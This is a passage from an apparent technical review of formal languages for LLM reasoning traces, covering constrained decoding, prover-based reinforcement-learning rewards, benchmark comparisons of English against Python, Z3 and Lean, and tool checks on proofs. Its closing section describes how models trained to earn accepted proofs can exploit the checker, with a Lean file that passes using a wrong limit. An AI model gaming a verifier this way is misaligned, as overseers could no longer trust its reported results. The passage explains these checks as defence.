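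Even with perfect files, a plan lists actions but not the reasons for them. In the block problems, Gemini's reasoning often contained a strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the towers from scratch. A reader of the plan has to guess this from the order of the moves. The parcel plan puts 7 kg with 12 kg, but it doesn't show whether the model had ruled out 12 + 9 or simply tried the 7 kg parcel first.

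## Getting a model to write in the language

Models normally reason in English. To get a trace in another language, a developer can describe the language in the prompt, block every token that would break its grammar, let the model reason in English and translate the result, or train the model with rewards from a checker. Many systems combine two or more of these methods.

### Describing the language in the prompt

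The easiest method is to explain the language in the prompt and add a few worked examples. This is enough for Python, as PAL showed, because models have seen so much of it. It is less reliable when the model has to follow an exact layout, even in a common format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) asked six open-weight models to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. With instructions alone, only 56% of the outputs had the required form.

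The instructions can also change how well the model reasons. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024), an early study of this problem, tested several models on school maths problems. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, scored 87% when the prompt only asked for JSON and 23% when it also specified the fields. Much of that drop may come from broken formatting, since 60% of the model's JSON answers to these problems contained parsing errors. But formatting errors cannot explain every loss. When asked to join the last letters of several words, Llama 3 8B scored 38 points lower in JSON than in plain text, although almost all of its JSON could be parsed.

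The order of the fields matters too. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response it wrote in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. The reasoning therefore came too late to affect the answer. A trace language should require the reasoning to come before the result.

More detailed instructions do not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, when writing JSON, lost 6.4 points on competition maths with only the grammar in its prompt, 8.8 with only examples, and 5.3 with both.

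### Blocking tokens that break the grammar

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of the output. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens the grammar allows next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. The software then sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

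$$p_{\text{mask}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed}]}{\sum_{v \text{ allowed}} p(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x_t$ is the next token, and the factor $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 otherwise. Masking guarantees that a checker can read the trace, but the trace can still fail the check. In a VeryTrace step, for example, the mask could ensure that `inference_type` contains one of the four step types, but it would not stop the model from recording 12 + 9 as 20, because the grammar allows 20 there.

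Masking also changes which grammatical texts the model tends to write, because the parser checks only whether a token can lead to a grammatical text, not how likely that is. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to token *a* and 0.1 to token *b*. Unmasked, its continuations would be grammatical only a tenth of the time after *a*, but every time after *b*. The mask allows both tokens, so their probabilities remain 0.9 and 0.1.

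Ideally, the software would sample from the texts the model would have written anyway, leaving out the ungrammatical ones. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the formula for this exact conditioning:

$$p(v \mid x_{<t}, \text{grammatical}) = p(v \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \frac{h(x_{<t}v)}{h(x_{<t})}$$

The function h gives the probability that a text will turn out grammatical if the model continues it without a mask. In the example, h is 0.1 after a and 1 after b. Before either token, h is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The correct probability of a is therefore 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, and that of b is 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. Masking makes a nine times as likely as b, although a should be slightly less likely.

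The error can be larger. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 can continue only with zeros. This leaves 17 strings, 16 of which start with 1. A model that gives all strings equal probability should write 00000 once in 17 attempts. With a mask, it writes 00000 half the time, because it chooses the first digit before the restriction takes effect.

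Exact conditioning is usually impractical because computing h requires summing the probabilities of all grammatical continuations. The model can instead write without a mask, with every ungrammatical text discarded. This gives the right distribution, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no limit on how many attempts it may take. The example with a and b would take about five attempts on average, but a long trace could take far more because it has many more places for an error. Several research groups have developed approximations between masking and exact conditioning.

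### What the format costs

Those approximations would be most useful if masking caused most of the loss in accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving models the same prompt with and without the mask. They used ten models, the four formats above, and tasks in maths, science, logic and writing. They define the "format tax" as the difference between a model's score in free prose and its score in a required format.

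For the six open-weight models, the prompt alone lowered accuracy on the three reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. There was a statistically significant loss or gain in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these it was already present without the mask. Masking raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 56% to 92%, but accuracy was still slightly lower than without the mask. Better masking could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

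One likely reason for the loss is that models reason less when they have to follow a format. About 71% of the formatted responses were shorter than the free ones. Answers that had been correct in free prose were most likely to become wrong when the formatted response was much shorter or much longer. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that a model needs enough intermediate text to work out the answer.

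Most of the recent closed models had no such loss. Without a mask, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1 to 3 points higher on average in the required formats than in free prose. The older GPT-5 nano lost about 5 points. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes such differences to how much spare capacity a model has. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, while the smaller Haiku lost 36 points in JSON. On this account, a required format lowers accuracy only when the problem is already near the limit of what the model can do.

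A strong model can still fail under an unfamiliar mask. GPT-5.4 nano handled JSON well, but a mask for XML lowered its maths score by 59 points. It often filled the answer field with a phrase about how to proceed instead of doing the calculation. Its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, had no such trouble with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for masked JSON and that this training did not carry over to other grammars. Designers of a new trace language should test for this problem if the provider allows custom grammars. For the Anthropic and xAI models in the study, masking was available only for JSON.

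In all of these tests, the format only required one field for reasoning in prose and another for the answer. A typed step language requires much more, and how accurately models write in actual logic and programming languages needs to be measured separately.

### Whether masking does harm

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argued that masking does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof considers a model that has finished its reasoning and is about to write an answer. Let Y* be the correct answer, T its length in tokens, and Zₜ the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. The mask divides by Zₜ at each step, so

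$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y^*)$$

No Zₜ can be greater than 1, so the correct answer can't become less likely, as long as the grammar allows it and answers in the wrong format count as wrong.

The proof compares masking with no masking, not with exact conditioning, so its result is consistent with the distortion described above. The table shows all three for the tokens a and b.

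| What the model writes | No mask | Mask | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical text starting with a | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Grammatical text starting with b | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Ungrammatical text | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Masking doesn't make either kind of grammatical text less likely. But if the correct answer starts with b, masking leaves its probability unchanged, whereas exact conditioning would make it about five times as likely.

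The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues agree with the proof, partly because of how they scored the answers. Gemma 2 9B got 0% on school maths problems in JSON without a mask and 87% with one. Only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs had the exact form required, so the 0% score is a poor measure of its maths ability. Lee and colleagues also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, which removes most of the mask's advantage and helps explain why they found a small loss from masking instead.

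The proof also covers only a mask on the answer, with the reasoning held fixed, whereas a native formal trace needs a mask on the reasoning itself. When Nguyen and colleagues extend the analysis to the trace, they conclude that a mask can help or harm, depending on which lines of reasoning it removes. In one test, they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually helped but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a maths competition by 6.6 points.

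Masks can be more useful when they include knowledge about the task. Allowing only answers of exactly four letters raised Llama 3 8B's score on the last-letter task with four names from 54% to 71%. In one case, the model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the mask led it to add the missing letter. A mask for typed steps could similarly prevent the model from citing premises that don't already appear in the trace.

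### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A model can avoid most of the loss in accuracy by reasoning freely before it writes anything formal. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, the model answered in prose and then converted its answer into the required format in a second call. Compared with writing the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and reduced it in 2. In the other, the model wrote a hidden reasoning trace before its formatted response. This significantly improved accuracy in 43 combinations but reduced it in 11. The two-call method is safer but uses about twice as many tokens.

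Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version that needs only one call. The model reasons without a mask until it produces the token that would normally end its output. The software then switches on the mask, and the model writes its answer in JSON. This added fewer than 15 tokens. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 2% when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71% when the mask began after the reasoning. The restriction on the answer was the same in both cases.

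This works well for someone who only needs the answer in a fixed format. It is less suitable for someone who wants a formal trace, because the model does its reasoning in English before it writes the formal text. The result is a translated trace or a certificate.

Asking a model to write formally probably does not change how it reasons in a hidden trace. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the length of the hidden trace depended on the difficulty of the question and hardly at all on the format, and at most 3% of the trace's sentences mentioned the format. The models seem to have reasoned much as they would have for a prose answer and formatted the result at the end.

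### Rewarding steps that a prover accepts

Training can make a model better at writing the formal text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, a program such as a checker scores the attempts, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training can also include a mask, as in *GrammarRL* (2026), where the model writes every attempt under the grammar's restrictions and so learns to write well within them.

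Chen and colleagues, whose records of logical steps came up earlier, call their method PRoSFI, short for "Process Reward over Structured Formal Intermediates". The model first reasons in English and then writes a list of steps. For the question of whether *Black Mirror* is popular, the steps could look like this:

```json
[{"id": "s1",
  "dependencies": ["h2", "h3", "h4"],
  "conclusion": "¬BingeWatch Karen BlackMirror",
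  "rule": "Modus Tollens"},
 {"id": "h_goal_false",
  "dependencies": ["h1", "h4", "s1"],
  "conclusion": "¬Popular BlackMirror",
  "rule": "Modus Tollens"}]
```

The names h1 to h4 refer to the premises from the earlier example: the rules about what Karen watches and downloads, and the facts that she has not downloaded *Black Mirror* and that it is a Netflix show. Each step may have at most four dependencies, which keeps the inferences small. The last step must have the identifier and conclusion of one of the possible answers. A prover then checks each step.

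The whole response receives one reward:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, at least one step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the correct format | 0.1 |
| Wrong format or other failure | 0 |

What matters for training is how this reward compares with those of other attempts at the same problem. The training algorithm, GRPO, calculates the advantage of each attempt as

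$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose a model makes four attempts. Three have the correct answer, but only one of these has no faulty steps. If the reward depends on the answer alone, the four rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, and all three correct attempts have an advantage of about 0.6. The update makes them all more likely, faulty steps included. With PRoSFI, the rewards are 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The fully verified attempt has an advantage of 1.7, and the two with faulty steps have −0.4, so they become less likely even though their answers are correct.

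### What the rewards changed

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 769 logic puzzles from ProverQA. Training took about 14 hours on eight GPUs. They compared PRoSFI with a reward for the answer alone and with a version that had to write full Lean proofs. The table gives the share of responses with a correct answer, then the share that also had sound reasoning. The extra set contains new, harder puzzles.

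| Training | Hard: correct | Hard: sound | Extra: correct | Extra: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer alone | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model answered 46% of the hard puzzles correctly, with sound reasoning in 9% of cases. Training that rewarded only the answer doubled the share of correct answers but left most of the reasoning faulty. In one example, the model concluded that a person had overcome a challenge because he was facing adversity and was either motivated or pursuing his goals, which is plausible but did not follow from the premises. Chen and colleagues also mention studies in which this kind of training made the reasoning worse.

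Lean improved both figures slightly on the hard puzzles and lowered both on the extra set, although the paper's text describes a general decline. The model received the full reward for only 14% of its responses to the hard puzzles, so it had few successful proofs to learn from. The proofs that compiled often consisted of a single automatic tactic, which can prove the result without following the model's reasoning.

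Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was sound. The researchers checked only 20 of its verdicts by hand and found it accurate for the model rewarded for answers alone and slightly too strict for PRoSFI. Still, occasional errors by the judge can't explain a difference as large as 22% versus 76%. PRoSFI also worked on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With eight islanders, one more than in training, 81% of its responses were correct and sound, compared with 48% for the model rewarded for answers alone.

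The absolute scores may not hold on other tests. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PRoSFI, as one of several comparison methods, and none of them got more than about 40% of the hard ProverQA puzzles right. Chen and colleagues had left out all puzzles whose answer is "uncertain", which makes guessing easier, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

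### Finding the step that deserves the reward

PRoSFI gives the same reward to a response with one faulty step as to a response with ten, and its reward does not indicate which steps were wrong. PROOF-R1, the system in *Learning to Prove*, scores each step separately. A step gets 0 if its form is wrong, 0.1 if its conclusion does not follow, 0.3 if its conclusion follows but the step misuses its stated rule or makes no real progress, and 1 if it passes every check. Later steps can rely on a conclusion only if the solver has accepted it. Credit for a correct answer goes only to the steps that the answer depends on, so the model gains nothing from adding true but irrelevant steps.

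The study measured the quality of the steps with a solver and fixed rules instead of a judge. On the hard puzzles, 59% of the steps by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed the solver's check after the full training, compared with 40% after training without the step scores. But only 19% also passed the stricter rule check. The newer Qwen3-8B reached 94% and 90% on the two checks, so the choice of model made a larger difference than the step scores.

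*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each response into an argument that the statement is true, an argument that it is false, and an argument that the premises do not settle it. Lean checks the first two, and each argument receives its own reward. Accuracy on six sets of logic problems was 93.7% with these separate rewards and 92.7% with a reward for only the final answer and format. When the researchers swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" arguments, accuracy fell to 73%.

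A control experiment with random rewards still produced 91.9% accuracy, compared with 90% before any training, so most of the gain from rewarding correct answers may not have come from the rewards. Giving the model a Lean version of each problem had a much larger effect, raising accuracy from 81% to 90% without training. Lean's error messages also helped the model repair its proofs, and the share that passed rose from 42% to 76% over several rounds.

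All three training methods start with formal premises that the model did not write. ProverQA supplies them with each puzzle, and in VeriLogic an AI system translated the problems in advance. The parcel problem comes without formal premises, so the model would have to write the van's limit in formal terms itself. A response with the wrong limit could still earn the full reward if its answer happened to be right.

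## Measuring what the language costs in ability

Training can make a model better at writing a formal language, but whoever chooses the language still has to measure its capability cost for that model. This is the accuracy the model loses, or the extra tokens or time it needs, when it uses the language instead of free English on the same problems. The capability cost can be negative, for example when a solver finds answers that the model would miss in English.

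### Setting up the comparison

The English baseline needs a full reasoning trace, unlike the answer-only baseline in Perrier's test of typed steps. Answer-only baselines are also hard to control. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), 29 open-weight models told to show no working still answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of the study's 36 models, a written trace added 2.7 points over its answers when it was asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points over its answers when it was forced to answer immediately.

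The comparison should use the same problems, grader and token budget for both languages. The budget has to include hidden reasoning, retries and any error messages the model reads. If the model gets three chances to repair its code in the formal language, it should get the same number of extra tokens in English, which it could use to solve the problem several times and take the most common answer.

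Comparing languages under the same token limit can also mislead if the limit is too small. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) had models translate logic problems for a solver. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's best result was 43% in first-order logic and 82% in English. With 20,480 tokens, it was 99.8% in first-order logic and 99% in English. The 39-point gap disappeared once the model had enough tokens to finish, so testing at least two limits is worthwhile.

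When a solver does part of the work, the comparison measures the combined effect of the language and the solver. This is fine for someone who plans to use both. To measure the effect of the language alone, a third condition can have the model write the formal text and work out the result without the solver.

Parse failures need their own count. If one program for the parcel problem crashes and another prints 3, both have failed, but better syntax would help only the first. Beiser and colleagues separate the two with a simple product:

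$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{execution rate} \times \text{execution accuracy}$$

The execution rate is the share of outputs that the solver can run, and the execution accuracy is the share of those that give the right answer. An overall score of 72% could mean that 80% of the programs ran and 90% of those were right, or that 90% ran and 80% of those were right. A mask or a better prompt could help more in the first case, and better reasoning or translation could help more in the second. Execution accuracy alone is not a fair score, because the programs that run may be the ones for easier problems.

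### A paired test on 500 problems

Suppose a model attempts 500 problems in both languages, with these results:

| | Solved in the formal language | Not solved in the formal language |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in English** | 340 | 60 |
| **Not solved in English** | 35 | 65 |

The model solves 400 problems in English and 375 in the formal language, so the cost is 25 problems, or 5 points. To judge whether chance could explain this, McNemar's test looks only at the 95 problems on which the results differ. If the language made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With b problems solved only in English and c solved only in the formal language, the statistic is

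$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-35)^2}{60+35} = \frac{625}{95} \approx 6.6$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that 95 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the loss in ability runs from about 1 to 9 points. The language probably does reduce ability, but the size of the loss is quite uncertain.

A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate groups of problems would give a p-value of about 0.06, which most researchers would not count as significant. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the variation in difficulty between problems.

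Small benchmarks often can't show whether the language reduces ability. With 50 problems and a split of 6 to 4, the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.75. Models' answers also vary between runs, so it is better to run each problem several times and compare the averages problem by problem.

The net drop of 5 points also doesn't show the 35 problems that the model solved only in the formal language. Someone who used both languages and could tell which of the two answers was right would solve 435 problems, more than with either language alone.

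### English, Python, Z3 and constraint programs

The broadest comparison of this kind is from May 2025. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, used 66 sets of reasoning tasks and four languages: English, Python, Z3, and constraint programs for the python-constraint library. These are the average scores of four models:

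| Model | English | Python | Z3 | Constraint programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 75.0% | 68.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 64.0% | 54.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.4% | 54.0% | 42.5% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.0% |

Most models did best in English. Jiang and colleagues describe QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, as the exception because it outperformed the other models in every language. But its average was still 6 to 13 points lower in the other languages than in English. The formal versions even had an advantage, since the models could revise failing code up to three times.

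The losses grew with difficulty. On easy puzzles about who is lying, QwQ-32B scored 93% in English and 98–99% in the formal languages. On a harder version of the same puzzles, it scored 58% in English, 38% in Python, 22% with constraint programs and 12% in Z3.

Many of these losses were parse failures. On 200 hard zebra puzzles, which involve working out who owns what from a list of clues, QwQ-32B's score fell from 44.5% in English to 2.5% in Z3. Only 11 of its Z3 programs ran, and 5 of those gave the right answer, about the same rate as in English. So few may have run partly because responses were limited to 16,000 tokens, which a long reasoning trace could use up before the model had written a program.

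*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, all now old models, on maths problems. It had the models reason only in code, only in English comments, in both or not at all, and then cut the number of tokens. At 30% of the usual length, Gemini solved 43% of the problems in code and none in English comments, while Grok solved 90% either way. At half the usual length, DeepSeek scored 17% with an ordinary trace and 53% with no trace, which shows how badly a cut-off trace can mislead a model.

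These results suggest that a tight limit can hurt performance less when a model reasons in code than in English, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Each limit was a percentage of what the model normally used in that format, so the formats did not have equal budgets. The scores are also consistent with a test of 30 problems, in which a single problem is worth more than 3 points.

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that a solver still helps on constraint puzzles that require repeated backtracking, where a model working in English has to keep track of many abandoned guesses. Together with Lee and colleagues' finding that most recent closed models lose nothing in a required format, this makes it unlikely that today's strongest models lose much ability when they use ordinary Python. A direct test of such models on 66 task sets would be stronger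 evidence.

### The choice among formal languages

Two formal languages can differ as much from each other as from English. Beiser and colleagues compared four languages on two sets of logic problems, averaging over seven models and eight styles of prompt:

| Language | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-order logic in standard symbols | 65.3% |
| First-order logic in the notation of NLTK, a Python library | 60.4% |
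| Answer set programming, a language of logical rules | 53.9% |
| Pyke's if-then rules | 45.8% |

The first two languages use the same logic and the same prover, so they differ only in notation. The 5-point gap between them is within the margin of error, but the gap of nearly 20 points between first-order logic and Pyke is not. *Making LLMs Reason* (Beiser and Penz, 2025), an earlier study, found differences of up to 53 points, depending on the language and on how much explanation the prompt contained.

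Some errors were specific to one language. Answer set programming has two kinds of negation, one for "this is false" and one for "nothing proves this", and the models combined them in ways that are syntactically invalid. In Pyke, the models left out line breaks.

The ranking of the languages also differed between models, so the ranking on one model is weak evidence of the ranking on another. Llama-8B averaged 55% in NLTK's notation and 7% in answer set programming, whereas a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did best in answer set programming.

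Small models could do better in the right language than in English. GPT-4o-mini's best result was 84% in English and 100% in first-order logic, where Prover9 did the deduction. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain, because the logic figure is the best of 16 combinations of prompt and dataset, while the English figure is the best of two.

### English proofs and Lean proofs

The largest gap appears in Lean. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 theorems from mathematical analysis, the field that deals with limits and continuity. Half are undergraduate exercises and half come from doctoral exams. The researchers asked 14 models for Lean proofs and three of those models for English proofs as well. Each table cell gives the number of undergraduate theorems proved, then the number of doctoral ones, out of 100 each.

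| Model | English, 1 attempt | Lean | Attempts in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 / 75 | 1 / 0 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 / 66 | 7 / 2 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66 / 42 | 1 / 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 16 / 5 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 13 / 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 6 / 3 | 8 |

GPT-5.5 judged 165 of GLM-5.1's English proofs fully correct, but Lean accepted a proof of only one theorem. GPT-5.5 could have overlooked gaps that Lean would reject, but it would have to be wrong about nearly all 165 proofs to explain the whole difference, which is not plausible.

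The models usually worked out a proof in English first and then translated it, so most of the loss must have come from the translation. They often cited theorems that do not exist in Mathlib or left part of the proof unfinished. *MathAdv* (2026) also reports that many failed proofs start from a reasonable idea and then use an unsuitable tactic or an invented lemma.

Models have much less trouble with single steps. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) divided textbook solutions in analysis into steps and stated each one in Lean. With eight attempts of up to 8,192 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 88% of a sample of 280 steps but only 21% of the exercises they came from. Claude Opus 4.8 did equally well on the steps but proved 14% of the exercises. If steps succeeded or failed independently, a model that proved 88% of steps would still prove about 31% of nine-step exercises. To prove a whole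 exercise, the models also had to find the steps themselves and fit the full proof into the same number of tokens.

In the tests by Pu and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, the models could not search Mathlib or try out their code. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) allows both, with up to 40 turns for each of 100 graduate and advanced undergraduate problems. By the end of October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the specialized system AlephProver had each proved all 100. The benchmark has no English baseline, but no baseline could be higher than a perfect score. Lean therefore does not reduce accuracy on problems of this kind for these models with these tools.

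Better tools can't fully explain the improvement, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same tools and proved only 26 of the problems, while Gemini 4 Argon proved 99. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16% because it usually used up its turns without submitting anything. Lean accepted nearly every proof it did submit, so counting the cases with no submission as failed mathematics would greatly understate its ability.

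The same distinction is useful while a system is still working on a problem. In *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model judges whether a failed attempt needs new mathematics or only a repair to the Lean code. The system solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad using a reasoning model with just 7 billion parameters.

### Scarce training data or a limit of the language

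Models may lose ability in a formal language because they have seen too little of it, as already suggested for Z3 and Lean. This fits the tests by Jiang and colleagues, in which Python usually lowered scores the least. If the explanation is right, training on more examples should help. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 28,000 additional solutions, in English and in the three formal languages. Its score with constraint programs rose from 20% to 37%, while its score in English rose only from 50% to 53%, so the gap between them shrank by almost half.

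Sun and Meel (2026) likewise report in *SAT-RL* that training with a solver improved results, including on kinds of logic problems that the model was not trained on. Nemotron 3 Nano, whose training included many Lean proofs, proved 4 of the undergraduate theorems in MA-ProofBench in Lean, while the larger GLM-5.1 proved 1. The Lean training may explain the gap, but the two models differ in other ways too.

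Training in one formal language does not always carry over to another. When Jiang and colleagues trained the small model only on constraint programs, its Python score fell by 16 points. Training in Lean also does not always carry over to new mathematics. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 50 competition-style problems and on 50 problems that first introduce their own definitions and lemmas. Models trained specially for Lean did reasonably well on the first set but were by far the worst on the second. The researchers suspect these models had adapted too closely to problems with little context.

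The other explanation is that the language itself makes the work harder. A Lean proof has to include conditions that an English proof can leave out, such as that a set is not empty or that a divisor is not zero. It must also keep apart kinds of numbers that mathematicians treat as interchangeable. In one Putnam problem from 2025, contestants had to find the best constants a and b for which

$$a\,x(\pi - x) \le \sin x \le b\,x(\pi - x)$$

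for all x from 0 to π. Axiom Math (2026) lists it among the problems that were easy for people but painstaking to formalize. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, its system needed 185 minutes and 6 million tokens, and the finished proof has 556 lines.

Lean is also hard to learn from a prompt. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that an explanation in the prompt is enough for their own small proof language, and might be enough for Lean if Lean were simple too. Other obstacles are in Lean's math library, Mathlib, rather than in the language. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), writing an English proof first raised the number of successful Lean proofs from 10 to 20 out of 63, but in some fields no proof succeeded with or without one, often because Mathlib lacked the necessary groundwork.

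The perfect scores on ProofBench are evidence against a fixed limit on accuracy, at least for problems that Mathlib covers well. Training data probably explains much of the earlier loss, although the newer models also improved in many other ways. To separate these causes, researchers could train copies of one model on increasing amounts of Lean and see whether the loss in accuracy approaches zero or levels off. More training would not remove all of the extra length of a Lean proof, because even a fluent writer has to state every condition the kernel requires.

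### Tokens, time and money

Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in cost. This table uses figures from ProofBench, averaged over all 100 problems. The last column divides the average cost by the success rate, so it includes the money spent on failures.

| Model or system | Proved | Tokens per problem | Time per problem | Cost per problem | Cost per accepted proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
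| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 420,000 | 6 min | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| AlephProver | 100 | not reported | 18 min | $9.35 | $9.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | 339,000 | 5 min | $0.23 | $0.23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64 | 1,290,000 | 8 min | $0.04 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 704,000 | 15 min | $0.78 | $3.00 |

GPT-6 Luna produces the cheapest proofs but fails on about a third of the problems. This may be acceptable, because Lean identifies the failures and a stronger model can then attempt those problems.

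Harder problems cost far more. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system averaged about six hours and $74 per proof on 672 Putnam problems, with a maximum cost of $1,469.

It is not obvious how best to use a fixed number of attempts. Klingner and colleagues compared 32 independent attempts with up to 32 rounds of revision based on Lean's error messages. On the problems with new definitions, revision raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate by 22 percentage points and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 24. Klingner and colleagues suspect that long error messages crowd out earlier information in models that cannot handle so much context. These differences amount to 11 and 12 problems out of 50, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

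Less formal languages can save tokens. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) compares free reasoning with two kinds of structured plan that a model writes before its code. It reports 2,000–7,000 tokens per problem for free reasoning and 200–700 for the plans, which were only 1 to 2 points less accurate on average. But free reasoning handled combinations of libraries better on a benchmark that involved many of them, so users would need to test the saving on their own tasks.

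## Checking a trace with tools

When someone reports that a trace passed, it matters which checks they ran. Lean's editor, for instance, puts a tick beside a finished theorem even if it relies on an earlier theorem that nobody has proved. Five checks cover most of what tools can establish. They are worth running in this order, because a trace that fails one check is not worth putting through the rest.

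| Check | Tool in Lean | Parcel error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trace parse? | Compiler | A missing bracket |
| Does every step pass? | Compiler and kernel | The step 12 + 9 ≤ 20 |
| Does it rest on unproved assumptions? | `#print axioms` | An added axiom that the parcels weigh 18 kg together |
| Is the proved statement the one in the question? | comparator | A limit of 28 kg instead of 20 |
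| Does an independent checker agree? | A second kernel, such as nanoda | A proof that exploits a bug in the first kernel |

Other languages have similar checks. Running a Z3 program covers the first two. For the third, Z3 can check the premises alone for contradictions, which would let it prove anything. If the problem is written in SMT-LIB, a second solver can read the same file.

How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A model can exploit the system without intending harm, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards anything else that gets past the checker.

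### A valid proof with the wrong limit

This Lean file claims that the van can deliver all three parcels in one trip:

```lean
def limit := 28    -- the question says 20

theorem one_trip : 12 + 7 + 9 ≤ limit := by decide
```

The file parses, and the kernel accepts the proof because 28 ≤ 28 is true. The proof uses no unproved assumptions, and any other correct kernel would accept it too. Only the fourth check can find the error, by comparing the theorem with one that has the right limit.

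The comparator tool does this. A person first writes the intended statement, with a limit of 20, in a file that the model cannot change. Comparator builds the model's proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel again and tests whether it proves the same statement. Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows the settings, which for the parcels could look like this:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
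  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["fewest_trips"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

`Challenge` is the trusted file and `Solution` is the model's. The last line adds a second kernel.

If the person who writes the trusted file misreads 20 as 28, the proof will still pass. If a model writes that file, the comparison shows only that the two files contain the same statement.

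### Placeholders and added axioms

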